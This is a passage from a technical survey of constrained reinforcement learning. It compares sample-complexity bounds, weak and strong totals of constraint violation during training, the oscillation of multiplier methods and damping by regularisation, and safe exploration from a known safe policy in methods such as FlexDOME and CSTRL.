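| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues | Many | Simulator, $H$ steps | $S^2AH^3\log m/\epsilon^2$ | Not covered |
| Vaswani and colleagues | One | Simulator, discounted | $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ | $SA/((1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\epsilon^2)$ |
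| Buckley and colleagues | Many | Simulator, discounted | $mSA/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ | $m^3SA/((1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\epsilon^2)$ |
| Wei and colleagues | One | Simulator, long-run average | $SA(h+k)/\epsilon^2$ | $SA(h+k)/(\zeta^2\epsilon^2)$ |
| Liu and colleagues | One | Runs of $H$ steps, no simulator | $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ runs | $SAH^5/(\zeta^2\epsilon^2)$ runs |

### Many constraints

With several constraints, Buckley and colleagues define the safety margin as the largest amount by which a single policy can exceed every threshold at once. A transmitter that could exceed either of two users' thresholds by 0.3, but both together only by 0.1, has a margin of 0.1. Adding a constraint can reduce the margin but never increase it. For strict feasibility, an extra constraint can therefore increase the number of samples needed both through $m^3$ and through a smaller $\zeta$.

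Going from one constraint to ten multiplies the relaxed rate by 10 and the strict rate by 1,000, if the margin stays the same. Buckley and colleagues suspect that $m^3$ is too high. They attribute the extra $m^2$ to their union bound, which has to cover every combination of rounded multipliers, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with $m$.

Their bound on the lost reward also contains a factor of $m$, because it counts the loss from tightening once for each constraint. This factor may be avoidable. In the duality argument for fair classifiers, the safety margin limits the sum of the multipliers, so the total loss from raising all the thresholds by $\Delta$ need not grow with the number of constraints.

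Buckley and colleagues report that an earlier strict method by Bai and colleagues needs a number of samples that scales as $m/(1-\gamma)^6$, compared with $m^3/(1-\gamma)^5$ for the newer method. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the newer rate is lower for up to three constraints, and the older rate is lower for four or more.

The number of samples required by HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues' method grows most slowly with the number of constraints. Their program leaves the thresholds unchanged and searches all models statistically consistent with the samples for the policy and model that together give the highest reward within those thresholds. If the true problem has a solution, this search also has one with high probability, because it probably includes the true model. The policy's true cost can exceed each threshold by the sampling error, which the required number of samples keeps below $\epsilon$.

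They bound the error for all policies at once and then apply a union bound over the constraints, so $m$ appears only inside a logarithm, but this gives a factor of $S^2$ instead of $S$. Buckley and colleagues argue that their own relaxed rate is better in most applications, because people usually write constraints by hand and so have far fewer constraints than states.

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues give their bound with all its constants:

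$$\frac{256}{\epsilon^2}\,S^2AH^3\log\frac{12(m+2)SAH}{\delta}.$$

For a small problem with 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and 3 constraints, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 80 trillion samples. With 300 constraints, it gives only about 26% more. That many samples is enough even in the worst case, and a program may well need far fewer. Still, a bound with a good growth rate can require too many samples to be practical.

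### Long-run averages

Wei and colleagues score each policy by its long-run average per step, so all values lie between 0 and 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 always means 5% of the range. The strict rate is $1/\zeta^2$ times the relaxed one, the same factor that appears for discounted totals after rescaling.

Their rates also depend on two other quantities, $h$ and $k$. The quantity $h$ limits how much the starting state can affect the total score, compared with the long-run average, and $k$ limits the expected time before a policy settles into the states it will keep visiting. The upper bounds also require an assumption about how much totals vary under each policy.

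The program still plans with discounted totals, but its discount factor is close enough to 1 that the result approximates the average. This approximation adds a third error to the violation. For strict feasibility, the program raises the threshold by $\epsilon\zeta/32$, and the optimisation, sampling and approximation errors are each at most $\epsilon\zeta/128$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\zeta = 0.1$, the increase is 0.00016 and the three errors total at most 0.00012.

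Wei and colleagues also prove lower bounds for strict feasibility. The bound containing $h$ applies to any method, including those that use earlier samples to choose where to sample next, but the bound containing $k$ applies only to methods that draw the same number of samples for every state-action pair.

Under a long-run average, a transmitter that switches off forever scores zero, so it can't meet the constraint, though it could with discounting. But an initial outage of any finite length doesn't affect the average.

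The result is again a mixture of policies, which can comply even if some of its members don't. Each run follows only one member, so a transmitter that draws a non-compliant policy will violate at least one constraint for as long as it operates.

### Learning without a simulator

A robot usually can't start from an arbitrary state. Liu and colleagues consider a program that learns from complete runs of $H$ steps and has to reach a state before it can collect data there. They use the cost form, so tightening the constraint lowers the limit from $b$ to $b - \Delta$.

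To encourage exploration, the program raises its reward estimates and lowers its cost estimates for actions that it has rarely tried. It therefore underestimates the cost of a policy, and $\Delta$ must cover this deliberate error as well as the others. The program updates its model only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, and uses only the data collected since the previous update. This limits the number of models that a union bound must cover.

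With $H = 10$ and $\zeta = 1$, strict feasibility takes $H^2/\zeta^2 = 100$ times as many runs as relaxed feasibility, the same factor as for the transmitter. The relaxed rate matches the lower bound for learning without constraints in this setting. Liu and colleagues compare their strict rate with the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues, replacing $1/(1-\gamma)$ with $H$. That bound is for discounted totals and assumes a simulator, so the strict rate matches it only by analogy.

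Their guarantee of zero violation applies to the policy the program returns at the end, but the policies it runs to collect data may exceed the limit.

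## Violations added up while a policy is still learning

A robot that learns in a real warehouse can hit shelves during training, even if its final policy satisfies every constraint. The final policy's largest violation does not reflect this damage, so theorists also add up the violations over all the episodes (complete runs) of training. The total depends on whether they let safe episodes offset unsafe ones, and on whether they add over episodes before or after taking the maximum over constraints.

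### Weak and strong totals

Suppose training lasts $T$ episodes and the program runs policy $\pi_t$ in episode $t$. The signed difference $b_i - V_i(\pi_t)$ is positive if the policy misses constraint $i$ and negative if it exceeds the threshold. The weak total adds the signed differences and then replaces a negative sum by zero. The strong total replaces negative differences by zero before adding:

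$$W = \max_i \max\Big\{0, \sum_{t=1}^T \big(b_i - V_i(\pi_t)\big)\Big\}, \qquad R = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^T \max\{0,\, b_i - V_i(\pi_t)\}.$$

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analysed learning methods under both measures and pointed out that the weak one allows errors to cancel. (Their weak total can be negative, because they leave out the final replacement by zero.)

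Suppose a policy misses its only threshold by 0.3 in every odd episode and exceeds it by 0.3 in every even episode. After 100 episodes the weak total is $50 \times 0.3 - 50 \times 0.3 = 0$, although half the episodes were unsafe. The strong total is $50 \times 0.3 = 15$. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one episode and drives too cautiously in the next, which doesn't undo the crash.

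Checking the weak total throughout training can still miss violations. If a policy exceeds its threshold by 0.3 in each of 1,000 episodes and then falls short by 0.3 in each of the next 1,000, the weak total is zero after every episode, while the strong total reaches 300.

If the strong total is at most $R$, so is the weak total, because replacing negative terms with zero never decreases a sum. The converse fails, as both examples show.

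Rewards have the same problem, because the optimality gap $V_0^* - V_0(\pi_t)$ of an unsafe policy can be negative. The strong reward loss adds up only the positive gaps, $\sum_t \max\{0, V_0^* - V_0(\pi_t)\}$.

Both totals use expected values, so even a strong total of zero allows a single episode to go badly.

### Adding over episodes before or after taking the maximum

The strong total $R$ adds up the shortfalls on each constraint and then takes the largest sum. One could instead take the largest violation in each episode and add those up, which gives $\sum_t \mathrm{Viol}(\pi_t)$.

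Suppose there are two constraints, and the policy violates the first by 0.1 in odd episodes and the second by 0.1 in even episodes. After 100 episodes, each constraint has a total violation of $50 \times 0.1 = 5$, so $R = 5$. But the largest violation in each episode is 0.1, and these add up to 10 over the 100 episodes.

In general, with $m$ constraints,

$$R \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{Viol}(\pi_t) \;\le\; m R.$$

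The first inequality holds because the shortfall on any one constraint in episode $t$ is at most $\mathrm{Viol}(\pi_t)$, so no constraint's total over the episodes exceeds $\sum_t \mathrm{Viol}(\pi_t)$. The second holds because $\mathrm{Viol}(\pi_t)$ is at most the sum of the $m$ shortfalls in episode $t$. Adding these sums over the episodes gives the sum of the $m$ constraint totals, each of which is at most $R$.

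The first two quantities are equal when the same constraint is the worst in every episode. The last two are equal when the constraints take turns, as in the example, where $mR = 2 \times 5 = 10$.

If each constraint protects a different user of the transmitter, $R$ is the total shortfall of the user who lost the most service during training. If any violation forces the operator to stop the whole system, the sum of the largest violations is the better measure, because $R$ can understate the disruption by a factor of $m$.

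### From a total to a number of unsafe episodes

A total of 15 is hard to interpret, but it limits how often the policy can miss a constraint by a given amount. Let $N$ be the number of episodes in which the policy misses constraint $i$ by $\epsilon$ or more. These episodes alone contribute at least $N\epsilon$ to that constraint's total, so $N\epsilon \le R$ and

$$N \le \frac{R}{\epsilon}.$$

With $R = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the policy can miss any given constraint by 0.1 or more in at most 50 episodes. The two alternating constraints each reach this bound. The number of episodes in which the policy misses at least one constraint by $\epsilon$ or more can be $m$ times as large, and in the example it is 100.

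*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) applies this argument to a strong total that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of episodes with a violation of at least $\epsilon$ then grows at most like $\sqrt{T}/\epsilon$, so their share of all episodes shrinks at least as fast as $1/(\epsilon\sqrt{T})$. If the hidden constant is 1, at most 10,000 of a million training episodes (1%) have a violation of 0.1 or more.

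This guarantee becomes much weaker when the total grows almost as fast as the number of episodes. The 2024 method of Müller and colleagues has a strong total of order $T^{0.93}$. If the constant is 1, the bound on the share of unsafe episodes is $T^{-0.07}/\epsilon$. When $\epsilon = 0.1$, this bound stays above 100% until $T$ reaches about $2 \times 10^{14}$.

Counting only episodes with a violation of at least $\epsilon$ leaves out small violations. To cover them, Müller and colleagues suggest raising every threshold by $\epsilon$ during training. A policy that misses an original threshold then misses the raised one by more than $\epsilon$, so the same formula limits the number of episodes with any violation. If the total grows like $T^\alpha$, they let $\epsilon$ shrink like $T^{(\alpha-1)/2}$, and the share of unsafe episodes shrinks at the same rate. For $\alpha = 1/2$ and a million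 episodes, this rate is $T^{-1/4}$, or about 3%.

Some unsafe episodes are unavoidable if the program starts with no information about the system, because it has no way to identify an unsafe action before trying it. Methods with zero violation in every episode need extra information, such as a policy already known to be safe.

### Solving the whole constrained problem in every episode

Efroni and colleagues proved that two methods based on linear programming have strong totals of order $\sqrt{T}$. Before each episode, each method estimates the environment from past data and solves the constrained problem for an optimistic version of that estimate. The resulting policy meets every constraint in the optimistic model, so in the real environment it can miss a constraint only by the model's error, which shrinks as data accumulate. The proof adds up these errors, so it doesn't need safe episodes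 to offset unsafe ones.

The drawback is computing time. In the more accurate of the two methods, the number of variables in each linear program grows as $S^2AH$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is about a billion variables, and the method has to solve a linear program of this size before every episode. The other method reduces the number of variables to about $SAH$, or a million in this example.

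Multiplier methods avoid this, because standard planning or learning software can handle their weighted score. Most practical systems for safe reinforcement learning use multiplier methods. But Efroni and colleagues could bound only the weak totals for the two multiplier methods they analysed. They suspected that the methods were responsible, so a better proof alone would not give strong bounds.

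### Why multiplier methods oscillate

In the lending example, the bank's program could switch forever between an accurate rule and an equal one. A policy that changes gradually can also go back and forth, and a simplified model shows why.

Let $x$ be the policy's current shortfall on one constraint, with a negative $x$ for a surplus. Let $y$ be the amount by which the multiplier exceeds its optimal value. A shortfall raises the multiplier. A multiplier that is too high makes the policy more cautious, which lowers the shortfall. With step size $\eta$, one round of training changes the two numbers to

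$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x.$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

The pair $(x, y)$ therefore circles the solution, and its distance from the solution grows in every round, by about 0.5% when $\eta = 0.1$. When the shortfall reaches zero, the multiplier is still too high, so the policy continues into surplus. The multiplier then falls, but it is too low by the time the surplus is gone, and a new shortfall begins. In a real decision problem, the distance can't grow forever because the policy's values and the multipliers are bounded, but the oscillation can persist.

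Shortfalls and surpluses nearly cancel over a full circle. The weak total therefore stays small while the strong total keeps growing.

Müller and colleagues observed this in a random decision problem with five states, five actions, five steps and one constraint that conflicted with the reward. Under the standard multiplier method, the policies kept violating the constraint throughout training. A larger step size made them oscillate faster, but no step size made the swings smaller. The standard method had better weak totals than a damped version, but worse strong totals.

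### Damping the oscillation

The damped version uses regularisation, which means adding terms to the objective to make it better behaved. With $\tau > 0$ as the strength of the regularisation, Müller and colleagues work with

$$V_0(\pi) + \sum_i \lambda_i\big(V_i(\pi) - b_i\big) + \tau\Big(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i^2\Big).$$

The policy maximises this expression and the multipliers minimise it. $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which is larger when the policy chooses its actions more randomly. The entropy term keeps the policy from jumping to a different action when a multiplier changes slightly. The term with $\lambda_i^2$ penalises large multipliers, so each multiplier is multiplied by $1 - \eta\tau$ in every round before the usual adjustment.

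In the simplified model, regularisation multiplies both $x$ and $y$ by $1 - \eta\tau$ before the update, if one measures them from the solution of the regularised problem. The squared distance then changes by a factor of

$$(1 - \eta\tau)^2 + \eta^2.$$

This is below 1 when $\eta(1 + \tau^2) < 2\tau$, so the pair spirals inwards as long as the step size is small enough for the chosen $\tau$. With $\eta = \tau = 0.1$, the distance shrinks by about 0.5% per round, and after 1,000 rounds it is 0.7% of its starting value.

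The spiral ends at the solution of the regularised problem, which violates the original constraints. At that solution, a multiplier strictly between zero and its cap must have zero slope, so $V_i - b_i + \tau\lambda_i = 0$ and

$$b_i - V_i = \tau\lambda_i.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$ and a multiplier of 2, the policy misses the threshold by 0.2. A smaller $\tau$ reduces this violation but requires smaller steps, which slows training.

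A last-iterate guarantee bounds the violation and reward loss of the final policy, rather than those of a mixture of policies. Müller and colleagues proved one for any number of constraints. If the environment is known, the final policy violates each constraint by at most $\epsilon$ and earns a reward within $\epsilon$ of the best, after a number of rounds that grows as $1/\epsilon^{10}$. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by 1,024.

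The exponent is so high partly because of the cap on the multipliers. In the proof, the cap must be large to force the violation down, as with the auditor's budget in fair classification, so it grows as $1/\epsilon$. But a larger cap also allows a larger violation $\tau\lambda_i$, so $\tau$ has to shrink as $\epsilon^2$, and the step size as $\epsilon^6$.

When the program also has to learn the environment, the same approach bounds the strong totals of both the violation and the reward loss at order $T^{0.93}$. This was the first bound below order $T$ on the strong totals of a method that updates policy and multipliers together in this efficient way. With the parameter values from the theory, any benefit appeared only after a very long training run, so Müller and colleagues tuned the parameters by hand for their experiments.

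*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) stresses that a last-iterate guarantee concerns the policy that the designer deploys, while a strong total concerns the whole path of learning. A method with a last-iterate guarantee could damage many shelves before it settles on a safe policy. A strong total of order $\sqrt{T}$ limits the number of unsafe episodes, but the last episode could still be unsafe.

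### How fast the strong totals grow

The table shows how the strong totals grow with the number of episodes, omitting constants and logarithms. The results with bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$ do not include a last-iterate guarantee.

| Method | Strong violation | Strong reward loss | Last-iterate guarantee | Needs a known safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | No | Yes |
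| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | No | No |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | $T^{0.93}$ | $T^{0.93}$ | Yes | No |
| Kitamura and colleagues, 2024 | $T^{6/7}$ | $T^{6/7}$ | Yes | No |
| FlexDOME, 2026 | Nearly constant | $T^{5/6}$ | Yes | No |

The 2023 method first runs a known safe policy to learn about the environment, then adds a penalty on the square of the violations. The penalty stops the oscillation but makes the planning problem in each episode harder. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) achieves the same rate without a known safe policy. Its learner uses a method designed for rewards that an adversary may change between episodes, so it can handle multipliers that keep changing.

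If all hidden constants are 1, the average violation per episode over a million episodes is 0.001 for the $\sqrt{T}$ rate, 0.14 for $T^{6/7}$ and 0.38 for $T^{0.93}$. The differences in rate are large in practice, unless the constants offset them.

A designer can still get a single policy from a method without a last-iterate guarantee by picking one of the $T$ training policies at random. The chance that this policy violates a given constraint by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $R/(T\epsilon)$. For a million episodes at the $\sqrt{T}$ rate, again with a constant of 1, the chance of a violation of 0.1 or more is at most 1%. The same argument applies to the reward loss. A small weak total does not limit this chance, since half of the policies in the alternating example are unsafe.

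### A buffer that shrinks during training

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, call their method FlexDOME. It combines regularisation with a buffer $\Delta_t$ that raises every threshold from $b_i$ to $b_i + \Delta_t$ in episode $t$. The buffer is large at first, when the program knows little about the environment, and shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/6}$. (They call it a safety margin, but it is a choice of the designer, unlike the safety margin $\zeta$, which is a property of the problem.)

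*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) had already used a buffer that changes from episode to episode, but its guarantee concerns the weak total, for which the sum of the buffers only has to cover the sum of the errors. Suppose the errors in two episodes are 0.2 and 0, and the buffer is 0.1 in both. The weak total is zero because the buffers add up to 0.2. The strong total is 0.1 because the unused buffer in the second episode doesn't offset the violation in the first. FlexDOME's buffer therefore has to cover the error in each episode separately.

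Once the buffer is at most half of $\zeta$, the proof bounds the largest violation in each episode:

$$\mathrm{Viol}(\pi_t) \le \max\Big\{0,\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_t} + \frac{4H}{\zeta}\,\tau_t - \Delta_t\Big\}.$$

$\Phi_t$ measures how far the current policy and multipliers are from the solution of the regularised problem. The second term bounds the violation $\tau\lambda_i$ at that solution, since no multiplier may exceed $4H/\zeta$. Zuo and colleagues show that both error terms shrink at least about as fast as $t^{-1/6}$. They choose a buffer that shrinks no faster than the errors and starts from a larger constant, so from some episode onwards the buffer exceeds the errors and the bound is zero. The strong total then stops growing, apart from logarithmic factors.

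This result is for $R$, the largest of the constraint totals. The proof bounds the largest violation in each episode, so it also gives the same bound for $\sum_t \mathrm{Viol}(\pi_t)$, without the factor of $m$.

The buffer reduces reward. Mixing the best compliant policy with one that has a margin of $\zeta$, with weight $\Delta_t/\zeta$ on the second, gives a policy that meets the raised thresholds and loses at most $H\Delta_t/\zeta$ of reward. Adding $t^{-1/6}$ over $T$ episodes gives about $\tfrac{6}{5}T^{5/6}$, hence the rate for the reward loss. A buffer that shrank faster would reduce reward less but no longer cover the error from the estimated environment. Zuo and colleagues say that changing the decay rates alone cannot bring the reward loss down to $\sqrt{T}$.

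FlexDOME requires a value for $\zeta$, which appears in its formulas for the buffer and the cap, but it does not require a known safe policy. The last-iterate theorem uses a different setup, which fixes the step size, regularisation and buffer according to the desired accuracy $\epsilon$. After about $\epsilon^{-4}\log(1/\epsilon)$ rounds, the last policy has zero violation and a reward loss of order $\epsilon$. The proof assumes that the environment is already known.

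### The size of the constant

The total violation stays nearly constant as the number of episodes grows, but the constant is very large. Until the buffer has shrunk to $\zeta/2$, the raised thresholds may be impossible to meet, and the proof allows for the worst possible violation in every episode.

Zuo and colleagues tested the method on random decision problems with 20 states, five actions, five steps and one constraint, over 80,000 episodes. The total on the constraint can be at most 5, and $\zeta$ at most 2.5. Even with $\zeta = 2.5$, their formula gives a buffer of about 4,900 in the last episode. The buffer would take more than $10^{27}$ episodes to fall to 1.25.

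The experiments use the buffer multiplied by $10^{-5}$, which makes it about 0.05 at the end of training. The theorem does not cover this smaller buffer, so the experiments test the idea behind the method but not its guarantee.

In these tests, averaged over five runs, FlexDOME's violation stayed close to zero and its strong total levelled off. The standard multiplier method and the method of Kitamura and colleagues oscillated, and their strong totals kept growing. The results were similar when the program received only noisy samples of the threshold and had to estimate its mean. Without regularisation, FlexDOME also oscillated.

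With a fixed threshold, FlexDOME lost slightly more reward than Kitamura and colleagues' method. In the test problems, the constraint's score is always 1 minus the reward. The two totals therefore add up to 5, and a policy that stays 0.05 above the threshold earns exactly 0.05 less than the best compliant policy. Larger buffers reduced the violations further but lost more reward.

### When the weak total is enough

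Liu and colleagues still use the weak total in their 2026 paper on learning without a simulator. They add the signed excess cost over all episodes and only then replace a negative sum with zero. They mention the stricter measure of Efroni and colleagues, but their main aim is a good policy at the end of training.

The weak total suits that aim if the program returns a mixture of all the policies it has run. The constraint value of the mixture is the average of its members' values, so

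$$\mathrm{Viol}(\bar\pi) = \max_i \max\Big\{0, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T \big(b_i - V_i(\pi_t)\big)\Big\} = \frac{W}{T}.$$

The alternating policies with differences of +0.3 and −0.3 make a mixture with zero violation, as the weak total indicates. Half of the training episodes are still unsafe, which harms no one in a simulator but could cause harm on a real robot.

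## Exploration that starts from a known safe policy

A robot that learns on a real warehouse floor may have to respect its limits in every episode, including the first. A bound on the total violation during training can't ensure this, and *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* states this limitation of its own guarantees. The methods in this section aim to run only policies whose largest violation is zero. They start from a policy known to meet all the limits with room to spare. For a self-driving car, Li and colleagues suggest starting from a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits.

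### Repairing a violation by mixing

Suppose a policy $\pi$ misses each threshold by at most $\epsilon$, and a known safe policy exceeds every threshold by at least $\zeta$. At the start of each run, the robot follows the safe policy with probability $p$ and $\pi$ otherwise. The constraint values of this mixture are weighted averages, so

$$V_i(\text{mixture}) \ge (1-p)(b_i - \epsilon) + p(b_i + \zeta) = b_i - \epsilon + p(\epsilon + \zeta).$$

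The right-hand side is at least $b_i$ when

$$p \ge \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \zeta}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\zeta = 0.08$, the safe policy must run with probability $0.02/0.10 = 0.2$. The other runs then contribute an average shortfall of at most $0.8 \times 0.02 = 0.016$, and the safe runs contribute an average surplus of at least $0.2 \times 0.08 = 0.016$, which offsets it.

The mixture earns $p\,(V_0(\pi) - V_0(\text{safe}))$ less than $\pi$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 0.2 here. It is 0.04 if $\pi$ earns 0.7 and the safe policy earns 0.5. Because $p$ is less than $\epsilon/\zeta$, repairing a small violation loses little reward when the margin is large. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.002 lowers $p$ to about 0.024.

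With several constraints, the designer can calculate $p$ for each one and use the largest result. The warehouse robot missed its collision threshold by 0.005 and its battery threshold by 0.02. Suppose a slower policy satisfies the collision and battery constraints with margins of 0.005 and 0.08, and also keeps enough aisles clear. The collision constraint needs $p = 0.005/0.010 = 0.5$, while the battery constraint needs only 0.2, so the robot must use the slower policy in half of its shifts. The constraint with the smaller shortfall determines the answer because the slower policy satisfies the collision constraint by only a small margin. Unlike the largest violation, these ratios don't depend on units.

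### Pessimistic cost estimates

The repair requires a bound on the violation of $\pi$, and a program that has just started learning doesn't have one. It can estimate costs from past episodes and add a margin for error. OptPess-LP, a method from *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, does this for a single limit $\tau$ on expected cost. If the program has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at a given step $N$ times, and the average cost was $\hat c$, it plans with the pessimistic cost

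$$\hat c + (1 + HS)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}}, \qquad Z = \ln\frac{16 S^2 A H T}{\delta}.$$

As before, $H$, $S$, $A$ and $T$ are the numbers of steps, states, actions and episodes, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The square root bounds the error in the average cost and in each estimated transition probability. The factor $HS$ is there because any of the $S$ next states may be more likely than estimated, and each can add up to $H$ to the remaining cost. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the pessimistic total is never below a policy's true expected cost.

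Before each episode, the program considers all policies whose pessimistic cost is at most $\tau$. It runs the one with the highest optimistic reward, which includes a bonus for rarely tried actions. The pessimistic costs keep this exploration within the limit.

At first there is too little data for any policy to pass this test, so the program runs the known safe policy until that policy's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and $\tau$. From then on, policies close to the safe one also pass, and the program can begin to explore. For margins up to 1, the number of these initial episodes grows at most as $H^4S^3A/\zeta^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

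The wait can be very long. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, a margin of 1, a billion episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the safe policy's pessimistic cost takes about 590 million episodes to fall below the midpoint, even if the policy follows the same path every time and all the averages are exactly right. An engineer would have to use narrower error margins, which the theorem does not cover.

The best compliant policy may also fail the pessimistic test. To compensate, OptPess-LP multiplies the reward bonus by a factor that grows as $1/\zeta$. The proof uses a mixture of the best compliant policy and the safe one that just passes the test, and shows that the mixture's optimistic reward is at least the best compliant policy's true reward. The total reward loss over $T$ episodes grows as $\sqrt{T}/\zeta$.

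*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to problems with too many states for a linear program. It assumes that rewards, utilities and transitions depend linearly on a fixed list of features, so the computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. Its algorithm runs the safe policy only when the uncertainty about that policy exceeds half of the margin. For a simpler version with one decision per episode, the paper proves that the number of episodes that use the safe policy grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

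Their proof contains the repair formula in another form. Let $e^*$ be the largest possible error in the estimated value of the best policy, and $e_{\text{safe}}$ the same for the safe policy. The mixture passes the pessimistic test if the weight on the safe policy is at least

$$\frac{e^*}{e^* + (\zeta - e_{\text{safe}})}.$$

Uncertainty about the best policy takes the place of the violation, and uncertainty about the safe policy reduces the usable margin.

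### CSTRL and its coin flip

OptPess-LP cannot try a new policy until one passes its test. CSTRL (Li et al., 2026) can try one in the first episode because it uses the repair formula during training.

The method is designed for problems with several rewards, such as speed and energy use. It measures how far each reward is below its best value among compliant policies, multiplies this gap by a preference weight that the user chooses, and minimises a smoothed maximum of the weighted gaps. This score is similar to the largest constraint violation, with each reward's best value among compliant policies as its threshold.

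In each episode, CSTRL does the following:

1. It changes its current policy to visit states and actions with high optimistic rewards more often.
2. It moves the result to the nearest policy that meets the limits under optimistic costs, which are the estimates minus their error margins. This candidate may break the true limits.
3. For each constraint $j$, it computes a pessimistic upper bound $u_j$ on the candidate's expected cost, using the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data.
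4. It computes the probability of running the safe policy. If $c_j$ is the safe policy's known cost and $\tau_j$ is the limit, this probability is
$$\psi = \max_j \frac{\max\{0,\, u_j - \tau_j\}}{u_j - c_j},$$
where constraints with $u_j \le \tau_j$ count as zero.
5. It flips a coin with this probability and follows the chosen policy until the end of the episode.

The excess $u_j - \tau_j$ corresponds to $\epsilon$, and the margin $\tau_j - c_j$ corresponds to $\zeta$. Step 4 is therefore the repair formula for the constraint that needs the most correction. If no candidate meets even the optimistic limits in step 2, the program runs the safe policy.

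Suppose an episode has 10 steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The limit is 3 and the safe policy costs 2. In the first episode, the candidate chooses actions uniformly at random, and its cost could be as high as 10. The formula gives $\psi = (10-3)/(10-2) = 7/8$, so the random policy is used with probability $1/8$. The expected cost is at most $\tfrac78 \times 2 + \tfrac18 \times 10 = 3$. Once the data show that a candidate costs at most 3.5, $\psi$ falls to $0.5/1.5 = 1/3$. It reaches zero when that upper bound falls to 3.

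With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that CSTRL runs has a largest violation of zero, if "policy" includes the coin flip. The proof assumes that all the error margins hold. The candidate's cost on constraint $j$ is then at most $u_j$, and the choice of $\psi$ ensures that

$$(1-\psi)\,u_j + \psi\,c_j \le \tau_j \quad \text{for every } j.$$

The program also runs one extra policy per reward in each episode to estimate the best attainable values, and the same argument covers these.

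CSTRL returns a single policy instead of a mixture of its training policies. It averages how often the training policies visit each state and action at each step, and the returned policy chooses actions in proportion to these averages. This policy has the same expected rewards and costs as the mixture, so it also complies with the constraints. Calculating the averages requires the true transition probabilities, which the program can only estimate. Drawing one of the training policies at random gives the same expected totals without requiring those probabilities.

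### How the margin affects the reward

Apart from logarithms and smaller terms, the returned policy's score is worse than the best compliant score by at most

$$H^2S^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{A}{T}}\left(1 + H\,\frac{d^2}{\zeta^2}\right),$$

where $\zeta$ is the safe policy's smallest margin. For a limit on the cost of a whole episode, $d = H$. When the margin term dominates, halving $\zeta$ makes the bound four times larger, and the program needs 16 times as many episodes to compensate.

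CSTRL runs the safe policy more often when the margin $\zeta$ is small, which lowers reward. The sum of the probabilities $\psi$ over all episodes grows at most as $\sqrt{T}$, so the safe policy's share of the episodes shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

The square on $\zeta$ may be unnecessary. One lemma in the proof bounds $\psi$ using $1/\zeta$, and the proof then replaces this with the larger $d^2/\zeta^2$. If the rest of the argument works with $1/\zeta$, halving the margin would require only four times as many episodes.

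Li and colleagues also give a version for users who haven't yet chosen their preference weights. It explores safely once, using its uncertainty as the reward, and then computes a compliant policy for any weights without running more episodes.

### When the safe policy is unknown

An operator may trust a controller without knowing its exact cost. In that case, the program first runs the controller until its measured margin is at least three times the sampling error. With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, this takes no more than

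$$1 + \frac{8d^2\ln(4nT/\delta)}{\zeta^2}$$

episodes for $n$ constraints. With $d = 10$, $\zeta = 1$, three constraints, a million episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 15,400. This is far fewer than in the OptPess-LP example because the program only has to estimate the total cost of one policy, without first learning an accurate model of the environment. All these episodes comply, since the controller is in fact safe.

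If no safe policy is known, the program has to find one and may violate the limits while searching. Li and colleagues use a game like the one in fair classification, except that the learner ignores the rewards and minimises the weighted costs. The search ends when the observed costs are so far below all the limits that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The mixture of all the policies tried so far then serves as the safe policy from which CSTRL starts.

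The largest violation in any episode is at most $d$, so a search of $t_s$ episodes gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{Viol}(\pi_t) \le d\,t_s.$$

With high probability, all later policies satisfy the constraints, so the total violation stays the same however long training continues. FlexDOME's bound on the strong total, by contrast, grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

The search takes on the order of $(H^4S^2A + nd^2)/\zeta_{\max}^2$ episodes, where $\zeta_{\max}$ is the largest margin that any policy can reach. For 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and $\zeta_{\max} = 1$, this is about 20 million episodes before constants and logarithms. The bound on the total violation is then about 200 million, which does not restrict a shorter training run. A designer who has even a crude safe controller would do much better to use it.

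### Rewards that change between episodes

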